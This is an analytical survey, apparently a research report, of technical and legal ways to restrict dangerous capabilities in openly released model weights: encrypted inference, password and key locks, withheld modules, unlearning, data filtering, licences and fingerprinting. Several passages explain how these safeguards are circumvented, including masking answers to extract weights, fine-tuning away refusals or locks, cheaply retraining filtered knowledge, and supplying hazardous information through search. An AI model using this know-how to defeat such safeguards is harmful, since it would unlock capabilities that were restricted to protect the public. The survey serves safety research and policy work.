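The owner could read each decrypted answer and reject anything that looks like weights, but a user can get around this check by adding a secret number to the answer while it is still encrypted. If the answer is 15 and the secret number is 4,208, the owner decrypts 4,223 and learns nothing about the answer, and the user subtracts 4,208 to get 15. This masking lets a hospital keep its patients' data private from the owner, but it also hides stolen weights.

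An appendix describes another version of the scheme, in which the owner also encrypts the prompt, and the encrypted prompt serves as the permission. The user must therefore send the owner the prompt in readable form. To protect users, Cheng and colleagues suggest that the owner encrypt it inside a TEE. This brings back the need to trust hardware, which the paper says its cryptographic construction avoids, although now the user must trust the owner's machine.

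A related technique, functional encryption, would let the user read the answer without sending it back. It still requires the owner to encrypt each prompt, and according to Cheng and colleagues it works only for a very small set of functions.

The paper estimates that FHE often makes a calculation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. An answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take between 2.8 hours and 11.6 days. A project page on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, also gives a slowdown of up to 100,000 times on ordinary processors. Since the owner must decrypt every answer, the model stops working for everyone if the owner's server goes down.

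### Bel-0

Recent systems are faster. On 30 November 2026, the Belgian company Belfort released a research preview called Bel-0, which runs Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted prompts. The company's announcement, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), reports that Bel-0 produces two tokens per second, more than 20 times the rate of the best academic prototypes. *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bel-0 uses eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and the model's original weights.

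Belfort's *Current limitations* lists a maximum of 128 tokens for the prompt and 513 for the prompt and answer combined. A prompt of maximum length therefore leaves room for an answer of up to 385 tokens, which takes more than three minutes. Each conversation consists of one prompt and one answer. Belfort describes most of the system's limits as known engineering problems.

Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions sans même les avoir lues* reports WIRED's finding that Bel-0 was about 70 times slower than an ordinary model and more than 600 times as expensive to run. The cost is the better guide because it includes the extra hardware. It puts Bel-0 somewhat below the range that Cheng and colleagues gave, though the comparison is rough.

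Bel-0, however, protects the user's prompts from the company that runs the model, while OML would protect the owner's weights from the user.

| | Bel-0 | OML with homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|
| The secret | The user's prompt and answer | The owner's weights |
| Who runs the model | Belfort | The user |
| Who can read the weights | Anyone, since Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model | The owner |
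| Who should hold the decryption key | The user | The owner |

Bel-0's arrangement is the usual one. *EncryptedLLM*, in which De Castro, Escudero and colleagues (2025) run the older model GPT-2 on encrypted queries, also gives the key to the user. (Bel-0's public demonstration is an exception. Creating a set of keys takes an hour, so according to Clubic all visitors share one key, which Belfort stores, and the company can read their conversations.)

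An OML version would probably be slower, because multiplying two encrypted numbers generally takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one. The user would also have to supply the hardware, and to get two tokens per second might need a server with eight data-centre GPUs instead of a good personal computer.

Faisal reports that Bel-0 chooses each token on encrypted data, so an OML version could send a whole answer to the owner for decryption at once. Language models write one token at a time, so if the owner had to reveal each token before the model could choose the next, a 300-token answer would require 300 exchanges.

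Protected hardware currently adds far less overhead. GPUs with this protection are now commercially available, so Cheng and colleagues' claim that large models cannot use TEEs for lack of such GPUs is out of date. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from a group at Stanford, describes a private chat system on an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode, and newer GPUs can run in that mode with little loss of speed. Inside a TEE, even the simple signature wrapper works as long as the hardware is secure, because the user can no longer delete the check.

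### What the owner learns from a request

Per-use permission restores several of the controls that a hosted service has. The owner knows which account is requesting tokens and how often, and can close the account immediately. The owner can also withdraw the model by refusing to issue new tokens, without waiting 30 days for a key to expire. However, in the basic scheme, old tokens still work for the prompts they were issued for. The formula doesn't tie a token to a date or a person, so a customer could also publish approved prompts with their tokens, or request tokens for a banned user.

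But the owner does not learn what the prompt says. If *h*(*x*) hides the input properly, a biology laboratory's question about crop disease and its question about a nerve agent both reach the owner as random-looking numbers, so the owner has no basis for approving one and refusing the other.

Cheng and colleagues claim that hospitals could use the best models without exposing patients' data to an outside service, and that owners could enforce safety policies before the model runs. These benefits are hard to combine. The owner could ask for the full prompt with each request, but the hospital would then be sending its patients' details to the owner, just as it would with a hosted model, and would also have to run the model itself.

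A zero-knowledge proof could in principle satisfy both sides. The user would run an agreed safety classifier on the prompt and prove that it labeled the input behind *h*(*x*) "allowed", without revealing anything else about the input. The owner would sign only requests that came with such a proof.

The classifier would still make mistakes, and users could look for them in private. A user would normally need a copy of the classifier to build the proof, and could use it to test rewordings of a forbidden question until one passed. The owner would see only the version that passed. The proof would also cover only the prompt, because the answer doesn't exist yet when the owner signs.

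In theory, homomorphic encryption could avoid both problems. The owner could publish an encrypted classifier along with the encrypted model. The user would run the classifier on the encrypted prompt and answer, then send the encrypted label to the owner with a proof that the whole calculation was correct. The owner would decrypt the label first, and would decrypt the answer only if the label was "allowed". With masking, the owner would never see the text, but it would see every failed attempt and could ban an account after too many. For each answer, though, the user would have to run two models under encryption, prove that both ran correctly and wait for the owner to reply.

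## Locking or removing capabilities in openly released weights

Encrypted files, attested hardware and permission tokens all lock the whole model, so a farmer with a sick cassava plant needs the same permission as a laboratory that works on viruses. A developer could instead publish ordinary weights that anyone can run, study and fine-tune, and restrict only dangerous capabilities, such as advanced virology. The developer can lock these capabilities inside the public file and give vetted laboratories the key, or ensure that the public file never contains them.

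### Passwords in the prompt

The simplest lock is a password that the user types into the prompt. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes three such designs. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a secret password. They did this to study how well testers can bring out hidden abilities. Tang and colleagues (2024) trained models to refuse every instruction that came without the right key phrase. SudoLM (2025) locks particular fields of knowledge and leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged.

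In all three designs, the password only affects when the model shows an ability. The ability stays in the weights, which the user can change. Someone without the password can fine-tune the model on good answers to prompts that lack it, and the model soon answers other such prompts well too. El Feghali and colleagues report that Greenblatt's team needed only a small number of examples to do this. They expect the same weakness in the other two designs, though the demonstration they cite is Greenblatt's.

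Ordinary refusals have the same weakness, as the thousands of abliterated models on Hugging Face show. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety testing. Hundreds of versions without refusals have appeared since its release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

Locket, another 2025 design, puts the lock in an adapter. When the developer merges the adapter into the model, the model refuses questions about the locked feature. This could work well on a hosted service, where the company chooses which adapters to merge for each customer. In an open release, users could leave out an adapter that came as a separate file. If the developer published only the merged model, it would still have the ability, and fine-tuning would probably remove the trained refusal that blocks it.

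### Two arrangements of the same weights

El Feghali and colleagues lock capabilities using the order of the weights. In their Tiered Language Models (TLMs), a secret key lists pairs of weight blocks to swap. Without the key, the published file runs as an ordinary model, called the public configuration. A user with the key can make the swaps to get a second model with extra abilities, called the keyed configuration. The swaps move weights without changing their values. This works because the same weights in a different order give different answers, as in the schemes that keep the correct order inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

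In a TLM, the key moves about 5% of the weights by swapping pairs of components between different layers. Each pair is either two attention heads, which determine how much each earlier word affects the next one, or two neurons from the layers' feed-forward networks. The key for the smaller of the two models, which has 180 million parameters, consists of 880 swaps.

A developer can't add such a key to a finished model. Randomly swapping 5% of the weights in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 74.7% to 50.8%. The model has to learn to work in both arrangements from the beginning.

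### Training both configurations

Here, *S* is the movable 5% of the weights and *R* is the rest. In the first stage of training, both configurations learn to predict the same public text. Training adjusts *R* to reduce the errors of both configurations, weighted equally, but adjusts *S* only to reduce the errors of the keyed one. Because training never tunes *S* for the public configuration, that configuration comes to rely mainly on *R*, so later changes to *S* damage it less.

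In the second stage the developer freezes *R* and trains *S* on private data, using the keyed configuration. The program minimises

loss = *L*(private) + β × KL(*P* ‖ *Q*),

where *L*(private) is the keyed configuration's average error in predicting the private text. The KL term measures how far the public configuration has drifted. *P* stands for its next-word probabilities before this stage and *Q* for its probabilities now, and

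KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*w*) × log(*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*)),

summed over every possible next word *w*.

Suppose the public configuration used to give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, and now gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The KL term is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. El Feghali and colleagues set β to 0.1, so this drift adds 0.0037 to the loss. A larger β protects the public configuration better but limits how much the keyed one can learn.

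The method extends to several tiers. Each tier has its own key and its own 5% of the weights, and a user at tier 3 applies keys 1, 2 and 3 together. The developer trains the tiers in sequence, with another KL term that keeps each new tier from damaging the earlier ones. The researchers built a three-tier model that learned German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. Its error on public English text varied by less than 0.005 throughout. For comparison, the errors of the 180-million- and 650-million-parameter models differ by about 0.34.

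Running both configurations at every step, as the paper did for its main models, roughly doubles the computation needed for pretraining. In separate tests at 180 million parameters, running the keyed configuration only at every twentieth step added about 5% to the computation, and the keyed configuration did nearly as well. The public configuration also needs about 6% more steps to match an ordinary model. If both figures hold together, training a public model as good as an ordinary one takes about 11% more computation (1.05 × 1.06 ≈ 1.11).

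### Spanish, instructions and 400 invented people

The researchers tested three kinds of private ability, none of them dangerous.

| Private data | Parameters | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens of Spanish | 650 million | Predicts Spanish steadily better | No improvement |
| Examples of following instructions | 650 million | Wins over 85% of comparisons | Wins about 15% |
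| 400 invented biographies | 180 million | Recalls all 400 | Recalls none |

Another model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the comparisons in the second row. Each biography gives a person's age, profession, hobby and salary, and the model being tested has to supply the missing fact exactly.

These results show that the two configurations can behave very differently when people use them as intended. For an open release, how the public file holds up under attack matters more. El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks on the locked knowledge.

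In one test, the attacker had half of the biographies and fine-tuned the public configuration on them. The configuration learned that half perfectly within a few rounds but recalled nothing from the other half, even after 100 rounds. In another test, the attacker knew part of the key. The researchers applied 100 random portions of the key at each size, and recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps.

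In the last attack, the attacker looks for the movable weights by size, because the private training tends to leave them smaller than their neighbours. A simple ranking by size identified them with an F1 score of 0.54, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. The attacker knew how many units to look for but did not learn which units to swap with each other.

### Why random biographies are an easy test

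The biographies are random, so knowing Alice's salary doesn't help in guessing Bob's. A model with no lock that had never seen any of the biographies also scored zero on the second half, so the zero isn't by itself evidence that the lock is strong.

The experiment does support a narrower claim. The locked model had stored the second half of the biographies, and training it on the first half did not recover them. This is an improvement over password-locked models, which could be unlocked with a modest amount of the private data.

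But a skill differs from a list of random facts because examples of a skill help with new cases. Training the public configuration on Spanish text teaches it grammar and vocabulary that apply to other Spanish text, so with enough text it will learn Spanish whether or not the weights contain a locked Spanish tier. A useful test would compare how much text the locked model needs with how much a similar model that never had a Spanish tier needs. If the locked model needed 10 million tokens and the other 100 million, the lock would be leaking. El Feghali and colleagues ran their extraction attacks only on the biographies, so it is unknown whether a locked skill would leak in this way.

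Even a perfect score on that test would only mean that an attacker without the key has to train the model in the skill from scratch. A lock in public weights therefore protects against outsiders at most as well as leaving the skill out of training.

The partial-key result also does not rule out better attacks. Guessing the whole key is hopeless, since even the smallest one holds about 48,000 bits. But an attacker who could tell whether part of a guess was right would face a much easier search, and exact recall of a biography is a crude test for partial progress. The paper gives no cryptographic proof of security. It lists structured key searches and analysis of the model's internal activity as untried attacks, and says that larger models may leak in new ways.

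### A 266-kibibyte key

El Feghali and colleagues have not trained a model with 100 billion parameters, but they calculate that the key for one would take up about 266 kibibytes. An adapter with a similar effect would take up 1.9 gibibytes, about 7,000 times as much. They consider the key's smaller size a practical advantage.

The key's small size doesn't look like much of an advantage. Anybody who can run such a model has already downloaded about 200 gigabytes of weights, so another two make little difference. A tiny key is most useful to people who want to leak it, because it fits in an email. All users of a tier share the same key, so a leak is as likely as with an encrypted file that has the same number of key holders, and a leaked copy does not identify its source.

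Like the key to an encrypted file, a TLM key restricts who gets a capability but not how they use it. But unlike any of the encrypted designs, TLM gives people without the key a model they can run offline, inspect and modify.

### Keeping the dangerous part out of the file

A safer variant stores the restricted ability in a separate piece that the developer never publishes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method developed by the company AE Studio with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small module of extra neurons to each layer for every sensitive subject. During training on biology text, the program updates the biology module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes freezes. Most of the biology knowledge should then end up in the module, which the developer can delete before release.

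The researchers tested GRAM on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. When they deleted a module, the model did about as badly on that module's subject as a model that had never trained on it. Fine-tuning on the subject did not quickly restore the model's ability. When they instead used MaxEnt, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, fine-tuning restored almost all of the ability.

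Because the modules work together and each can be included or left out, four of them give 16 possible versions of the model from one training run. The developer could publish the version with no modules and send a virology laboratory the one it needs. A leaked module would spread just like a leaked key. Until then, an attacker cannot find the module in the public file, because it isn't there. A TLM's public file, by contrast, contains everything except the order of the swaps.

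El Feghali and colleagues object that withholding weights goes against open science because outside researchers can't study the hidden part. The objection is reasonable, though a locked tier that nobody can open is not much easier to study than withheld weights.

A simpler method did nearly as well as GRAM. The developer trains a model on filtered data, then trains an adapter on the sensitive subject and withholds it. GRAM did better when several subjects were active at once, and when half of the training data had no subject labels. Anthropic says that it has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested it at frontier scale, and that the evaluations measure only how well a model predicts text. Roland and colleagues also leave open how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions.

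### Safeguards added after training

A developer that does not need to give anyone the capability can try to remove it, without using keys or modules. Many researchers have tried to remove such a capability from a finished model, or to train the model so that fine-tuning no longer restores it, but the results have been poor. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in 2025 that users could undo such tamper-resistant training in minutes with a few dozen examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports slightly better results, with the best methods resisting several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

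The attacker may not need dangerous material. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored knowledge that had supposedly been removed from a model. These methods seem mostly to hide knowledge rather than erase it. They may still be worth adding to other defences, but they do not justify releasing a dangerous model.

### Filtering the training data

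The strongest results come from models trained without the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A simple program searched each training document for words such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two such words could then go through a small classifier that flagged which to remove. This filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search caught, about 8% of the main training set.

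The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt did not list the possible answers. The researchers found no loss of ability in other subjects. They then fine-tuned the models on scientific text related to biological threats, and report that the models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal values when a forbidden topic comes up. It quickly stopped working even after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text.

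Anthropic also tried filtering in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the level of random guessing, and the model kept its useful abilities. But Casper and colleagues mention that filtering had little effect in one test with gpt-oss, and suggest that it works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for habits such as refusing.

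### Teaching it back for less than $100

Fine-tuning on three hundred million tokens takes little computation. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run takes about ten hours on an NVIDIA H200, which costs about $50 to rent for that time. They conclude that anyone with suitable training text could reverse the filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still resistant during that run, so full recovery may cost more. Even at ten times the price, most people who wanted to do harm could afford it.

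Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, also trained their own protein language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on data without any viral proteins. Such models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to design proteins and predict the effects of mutations. Leaving out viral proteins made the largest model clearly worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but it stayed about as good with other proteins.

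Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations), or $47 to $79 of rented computing. The original training took about 5,700 exaFLOPs by the usual rule of thumb (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens), so the attacker needs less than half a percent of the original computation.

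In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) try to increase the amount of training needed to restore a removed capability. They filter the training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they take one step that adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and measured how many tokens of medical papers a model needed to catch up with one trained on unfiltered data.

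| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering plus unlearning after training | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering single words and word pieces | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering plus suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression made the attacker's work 20 times greater in the larger model. The model lost almost no general ability, though its ability in biology fell somewhat. The attack still required only two million tokens, about as much text as 16 long books, and the gain shrank when the researchers continued the attack. On actual medical questions, the suppressed model ended up level with the one trained on word-by-word filtered text.

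These token counts are not comparable with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the models, subjects and tests all differ. The table's first row is worrying because the larger filtered model needed no more text than the small one to catch up. It did need about seven times as much computation, since a larger model uses more computation per token, but computation is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues found a more encouraging trend in protein models, where larger models also needed more data.

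For a very dangerous subject, the hardest part of retraining a model may be finding the text to train it on. Medical papers are free to download, but a good collection of documents on weaponising a virus is not, and a developer that filters out such documents is very unlikely to publish them. Maiwald and colleagues accept that suitable data may not be readily available and that some attackers lack the skill to fine-tune a model. These are real obstacles for a lone amateur but smaller ones for a state laboratory, which may already have the documents. Anyone who succeeds can upload the retrained model for everybody else.

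### Knowledge supplied at the time of use

A user can also get around a filter without any training, because O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with search. A model that reasons well may need only a few papers in its prompt to make up for what its training left out.

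Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models of up to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, they fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the removed subject, but they still did better on it than smaller GRAM models. A very large filtered model could therefore answer questions about viruses better than a small unfiltered model that raises no concern.

Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Virology is a favourable case because it is a fairly distinct field with its own vocabulary. Cybersecurity is harder to separate because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. If GLM 5.2's training had left out enough cybersecurity knowledge to make it useless to an intruder, it would probably have been useless to Hugging Face's investigators as well. A keyed tier or a separate module could have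 restored that knowledge, provided the investigators had obtained the key or module before the attack.

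## Licences, anti-circumvention law and tracing

A developer can also publish readable weights and forbid certain uses in a licence. This is the usual way to set rules for an open-weight model, and users keep full white-box access. But a licence cannot block a forbidden use. To enforce it, the developer has to discover the breach, identify who committed it and have a legal claim against that person.

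### What four licences allow

GLM 5.2, the model that Hugging Face's investigators used, comes with the MIT licence. Anyone who obtains a copy may use, change, share or sell it, as long as copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. Using GLM 5.2 to write malware does not breach the licence, though it may well break criminal law.

Other developers add an acceptable-use policy. According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), these policies list content that users may not generate and whole fields in which they may not use the model. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, users promise not to use the model for terrorism or the exploitation of children, and not to let others do so. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans dangerous, illegal and malicious activities, and Google can change the list.

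A responsible-AI licence (RAIL) lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions on the next user. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) argued for such licences in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*. In the same year, the BigScience research project used one for its language model BLOOM. BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, so a hospital could breach it even with good intentions.

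The table compares these two licences with Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) and Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover Gemma models before version 4.

| | GLM 5.2 (MIT) | Llama 4 | Gemma before version 4 | BLOOM (RAIL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | None | Those in Meta's policy | Those in Google's policy | Those in an attached list |
| Duty when passing the model on | Include the notice | Include the licence and display "Built with Llama" | Include the terms and bind recipients to the use restrictions | Include the licence and bind recipients to the use restrictions |
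| Power over users who break the rules | None | End the licence | End the licence or restrict use | Restrict use |

Google and BigScience both reserve the right to restrict use of their models "remotely or otherwise", but neither can do so once the file is on someone's private disk. An encrypted release would make the clause enforceable to some extent, because the key broker could refuse to issue the next key.

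Some leading developers have moved away from use restrictions. Google announced in *Gemma 4* (2026) that its most capable open models would come under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that does not prohibit particular uses. Google said it chose this licence because developers already understand the terms. OpenAI's gpt-oss has the same licence.

### Copies that change hands

Suppose Alice clicks "I Accept" on Meta's website and downloads Llama 4. She gives the file to Bob without the licence, and Bob puts it on BitTorrent, where Carol finds it. Alice has broken the terms she accepted, but Carol has never seen them.

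Meta tries to reach Carol with a clause that binds anybody who uses or distributes any part of the model. Google goes further, defining Gemma as the weights "regardless of the source that you obtained it from" and counting a model trained to imitate Gemma as a derivative. But US courts generally enforce terms that a user never clicked to accept only if the user knew about them or could hardly have missed them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a link at the bottom of every page of a shop's website was not enough. If Carol has no contract with Meta, Meta needs a right that holds against strangers, and the obvious candidate is copyright.

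Stricter terms also have little effect when the same model is available under looser ones. NVIDIA's *zai-org GLM-5.2* offers GLM-5.2 for download under NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement, but users can get the same model from its developer under the MIT licence.

Rules about who may use a model have the same problem. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the European Union. The restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain the models. An EU company that ignores it can run the model file as easily as a company elsewhere.

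### What a court could order

If a user breaks the rules of the Llama licence, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. Meta cannot check whether the user has done so. It could ask a court for an order and damages, but contract damages normally compensate the party that sued. If somebody uses Llama to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital bears most of the loss and Meta hardly any.

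Copyright offers stronger remedies. A US court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proof of loss, if the owner registered the work in time. But a use that the licence forbids is not always an infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), players of an online game broke its terms by using a program that played for them. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was a breach of contract but not copyright infringement, because cheating at a game is not one of the acts that copyright reserves to the owner. The same reasoning could well apply to someone who downloads a model lawfully and then asks it for malware.

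Other open-source licence terms have fared better in court. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit treated the duty to credit the author and mark changes as a condition of permission to copy, so a company that ignored it could be infringing copyright. Licence drafters can also write use restrictions as conditions, but *MDY* suggests that the wording alone may not be enough to make a breach an infringement.

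Despite these weaknesses, people applying a licence can consider the purpose of a use, whereas a filter may have only the text. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites researchers and government agencies to apply for uses that the Llama licence forbids, and promises to consider them case by case. A judge could also consider why somebody wanted the malware.

### Enforcement on record

No court appears to have enforced a use restriction in an open-weight licence. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) found many open violations of AI companies' terms. They found that developers had suspended accounts, but found none that had sought damages or a court order. They may have missed private letters and settlements, and developers may have sued since 2024.

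Suing over a licence violation may not be worthwhile, as a well-known example shows. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Llama 2, whose policy forbade military use. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it could not switch the model off, and a judgment from a Californian court would have had little effect in China.

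After the weights of the first Llama model leaked in March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright takedown notice for a program that downloaded them. Such notices take effect without a court ruling on ownership, so this one did not settle whether copyright protects model weights.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Copyright requires a human author and at least a little originality. Those who think it covers model weights point to the developer's choices of data, design and training settings. They also compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which US courts have protected since the 1980s. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* quotes a similar comparison by the Abundance Institute, although the institute was arguing about free speech.

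The comparison is weak on human authorship. Object code is a mechanical translation of source code that a person wrote, whereas a training program sets the weights by adjusting billions of numbers until the errors are small. No engineer chooses or could predict any individual number. Under *Feist v. Rural* (1991), effort and expense do not establish copyright, so spending $100 million on a training run is not enough by itself. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that a US copyright needs a human author.

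Henderson and Lemley conclude that weights are largely not copyrightable, and theirs looks like the stronger argument under American law. The answer may differ elsewhere, although EU law requires the author's own intellectual creation, which is also hard to find in a weight file. The United Kingdom protects some computer-generated works without a human author and gives the copyright to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create them, though the government has consulted on abolishing this rule. No appeals court in the United States or the EU seems to have decided whether model weights are copyrightable.

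Meta drafted its licence to avoid specifying which rights it holds, granting permission under its "intellectual property or other rights". GLM 5.2's licence names Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.AI, as copyright owner, but this does not prove ownership.

If the weights are not protected by copyright, a licence rests mainly on contract. Meta would still have a claim against Alice, who clicked to accept the terms. Carol would need no permission to copy the weights, so unless she had agreed to the terms in some other way, Meta would have no permission to withdraw. Even the claim against Alice might fail, because some US courts refuse to enforce contracts that merely recreate a copyright. Henderson and Lemley expect responsible-use clauses to survive this objection better than clauses against training competing models, since a ban on building weapons, for example, is quite unlike a ban on copying.

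### Breaking a lock as an offence

Encryption could give a developer legal claims against people who never agreed to its licence. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a protected work. Circumvention includes decrypting an encrypted work without the owner's authority. Anyone who broke the encryption themselves would be liable, even if they had never heard of the licence. Courts can award damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and wilful offenders who act for profit risk up to five years in prison for a first offence.

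The section also bans trafficking in circumvention tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against a website that published a program for decrypting DVD films. The court accepted that code is speech but held that the law could still restrict it because of what it does. A developer could try the same argument against someone who publishes a tool for extracting weights from a protected chip.

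Section 1201 covers only works that copyright protects, so decrypting the weights falls outside it if they are not such a work. The developer could try to get around this by encrypting human-written software in the same package, so that anyone who broke the encryption would gain access to that too. US courts have resisted similar efforts by manufacturers of printer cartridges and garage-door openers. In the garage-door case, *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the Federal Circuit required some connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY*, so the result might depend on where the developer sues.

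Anti-circumvention law is harder to apply to a leaked key than to a broken cipher, because someone who receives the master key to an encrypted model file opens the file in the ordinary way. In 2004 a federal court in New York held that using another person's valid password is not circumvention, but a court in California disagreed in 2010. Once someone has posted a decrypted copy, later users have no encryption to break, so only ordinary copyright, if there is any, applies to them.

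Section 1201 is also not much help against misuse by approved customers. A customer who attacks the chip to run the model without its filter is decrypting without permission. But a customer who gets a forbidden answer through prompting hasn't broken the encryption or seen the weights, so this is hard to describe as gaining access to a protected work.

Article 6 of the EU's 2001 Copyright Directive contains a similar ban on circumvention. It covers works protected by copyright or related rights, and databases protected by a separate EU right. Model weights seem to fit the database right poorly, even though it rewards investment rather than creativity, because a database has to consist of independent items that people can consult individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The right is also largely reserved for makers based in the EU.

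If a court instead classified weights as a computer program, the directive's anti-circumvention rule might not apply, because a separate directive covers software. The software directive targets people who distribute circumvention tools or possess them for commercial purposes, but it contains no general ban on using them.

Trade-secret law may offer a better claim, since it requires no originality. Publishing readable weights destroys any secret in them, while an encrypted release might preserve it if the developer takes reasonable precautions. A customer who breached a duty of confidence by posting the weights could then be liable. US law permits reverse engineering of a lawfully obtained product, so the developer would want a contract that forbids it. After a leak, the developer can pursue the leaker but has little recourse against the thousands of people who later download the weights,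 because they are no longer secret.

### Research on a locked model

Anti-circumvention law can also hinder people who want to examine a model for faults. Section 1201 exempts encryption research, but this covers the study of flaws in the encryption, not of the content it protects. Researchers must also have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully and tried in good faith to get permission. Another exemption allows security testing of a computer with its owner's consent. A biologist who decrypts a model to test how much information about viruses it can provide fits neither exemption very well.

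Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions to section 1201. In 2024 researchers asked for one that would cover tests of generative AI for bias and similar faults. They were mostly testing hosted models, and the Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, largely because the obstacles they described came from companies' control of their own platforms and not from section 1201. Researchers with an encrypted model file on their own server would have a stronger case, because the encryption itself would block their tests.

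Under the recitals of the EU directive, legal protection for technical locks should not hinder research into cryptography. Article 6 also requires member states to ensure that users can benefit from certain copyright exceptions, including one for scientific research, if rights holders do not arrange this voluntarily. This duty generally does not apply to works supplied online on agreed contractual terms, which is how a developer would probably supply an encrypted model.

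Anti-circumvention law most deters people who publish under their own names. A university's lawyers may forbid a project that an anonymous attacker would start without hesitation. A developer could reduce this problem by promising in the licence not to sue good-faith researchers.

### Fingerprints and deposits

A licence is of little use if the developer never hears of a breach. Cheng and colleagues try to detect breaches with OML 1.0, a version of their scheme they consider ready for use. It uses secret tests of companies that offer the model to the public, in place of a permission check by the model itself. Users get readable weights and can fine-tune them.

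1. The owner trains secret pairs of prompts and answers, called fingerprints, into the model.
2. A company that wants to host the model signs a licence and deposits money as collateral.
3. The host reports each query to a platform and receives a signed permission for it.
4. Testers, whom the scheme calls provers, pose as ordinary customers and send the host some of the secret prompts.
5. If the host returns the secret answer and the platform has no record of the query, the platform takes the deposit.

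For the first step the owner minimises

loss = *a* × *L*(tasks) + *b* × *L*(fingerprints) + *c* × *R*,

where the two *L* terms measure the model's errors on ordinary tasks and on the secret pairs, *R* penalises forgetting, and *a*, *b* and *c* set their relative importance. Without the first and last terms, the model might learn its fingerprints perfectly and become worse at everything else.

Fingerprints that use random characters as secret prompts do the least damage to the model, but a host can recognise and block those prompts. Prompts in normal English are harder to spot but interfere more with what the model has learned. Cheng and colleagues reduced this damage by averaging the new weights with the original ones during training. This let them put 1,024 fingerprints into Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, while keeping its average score on six multiple-choice tests close to the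 original.

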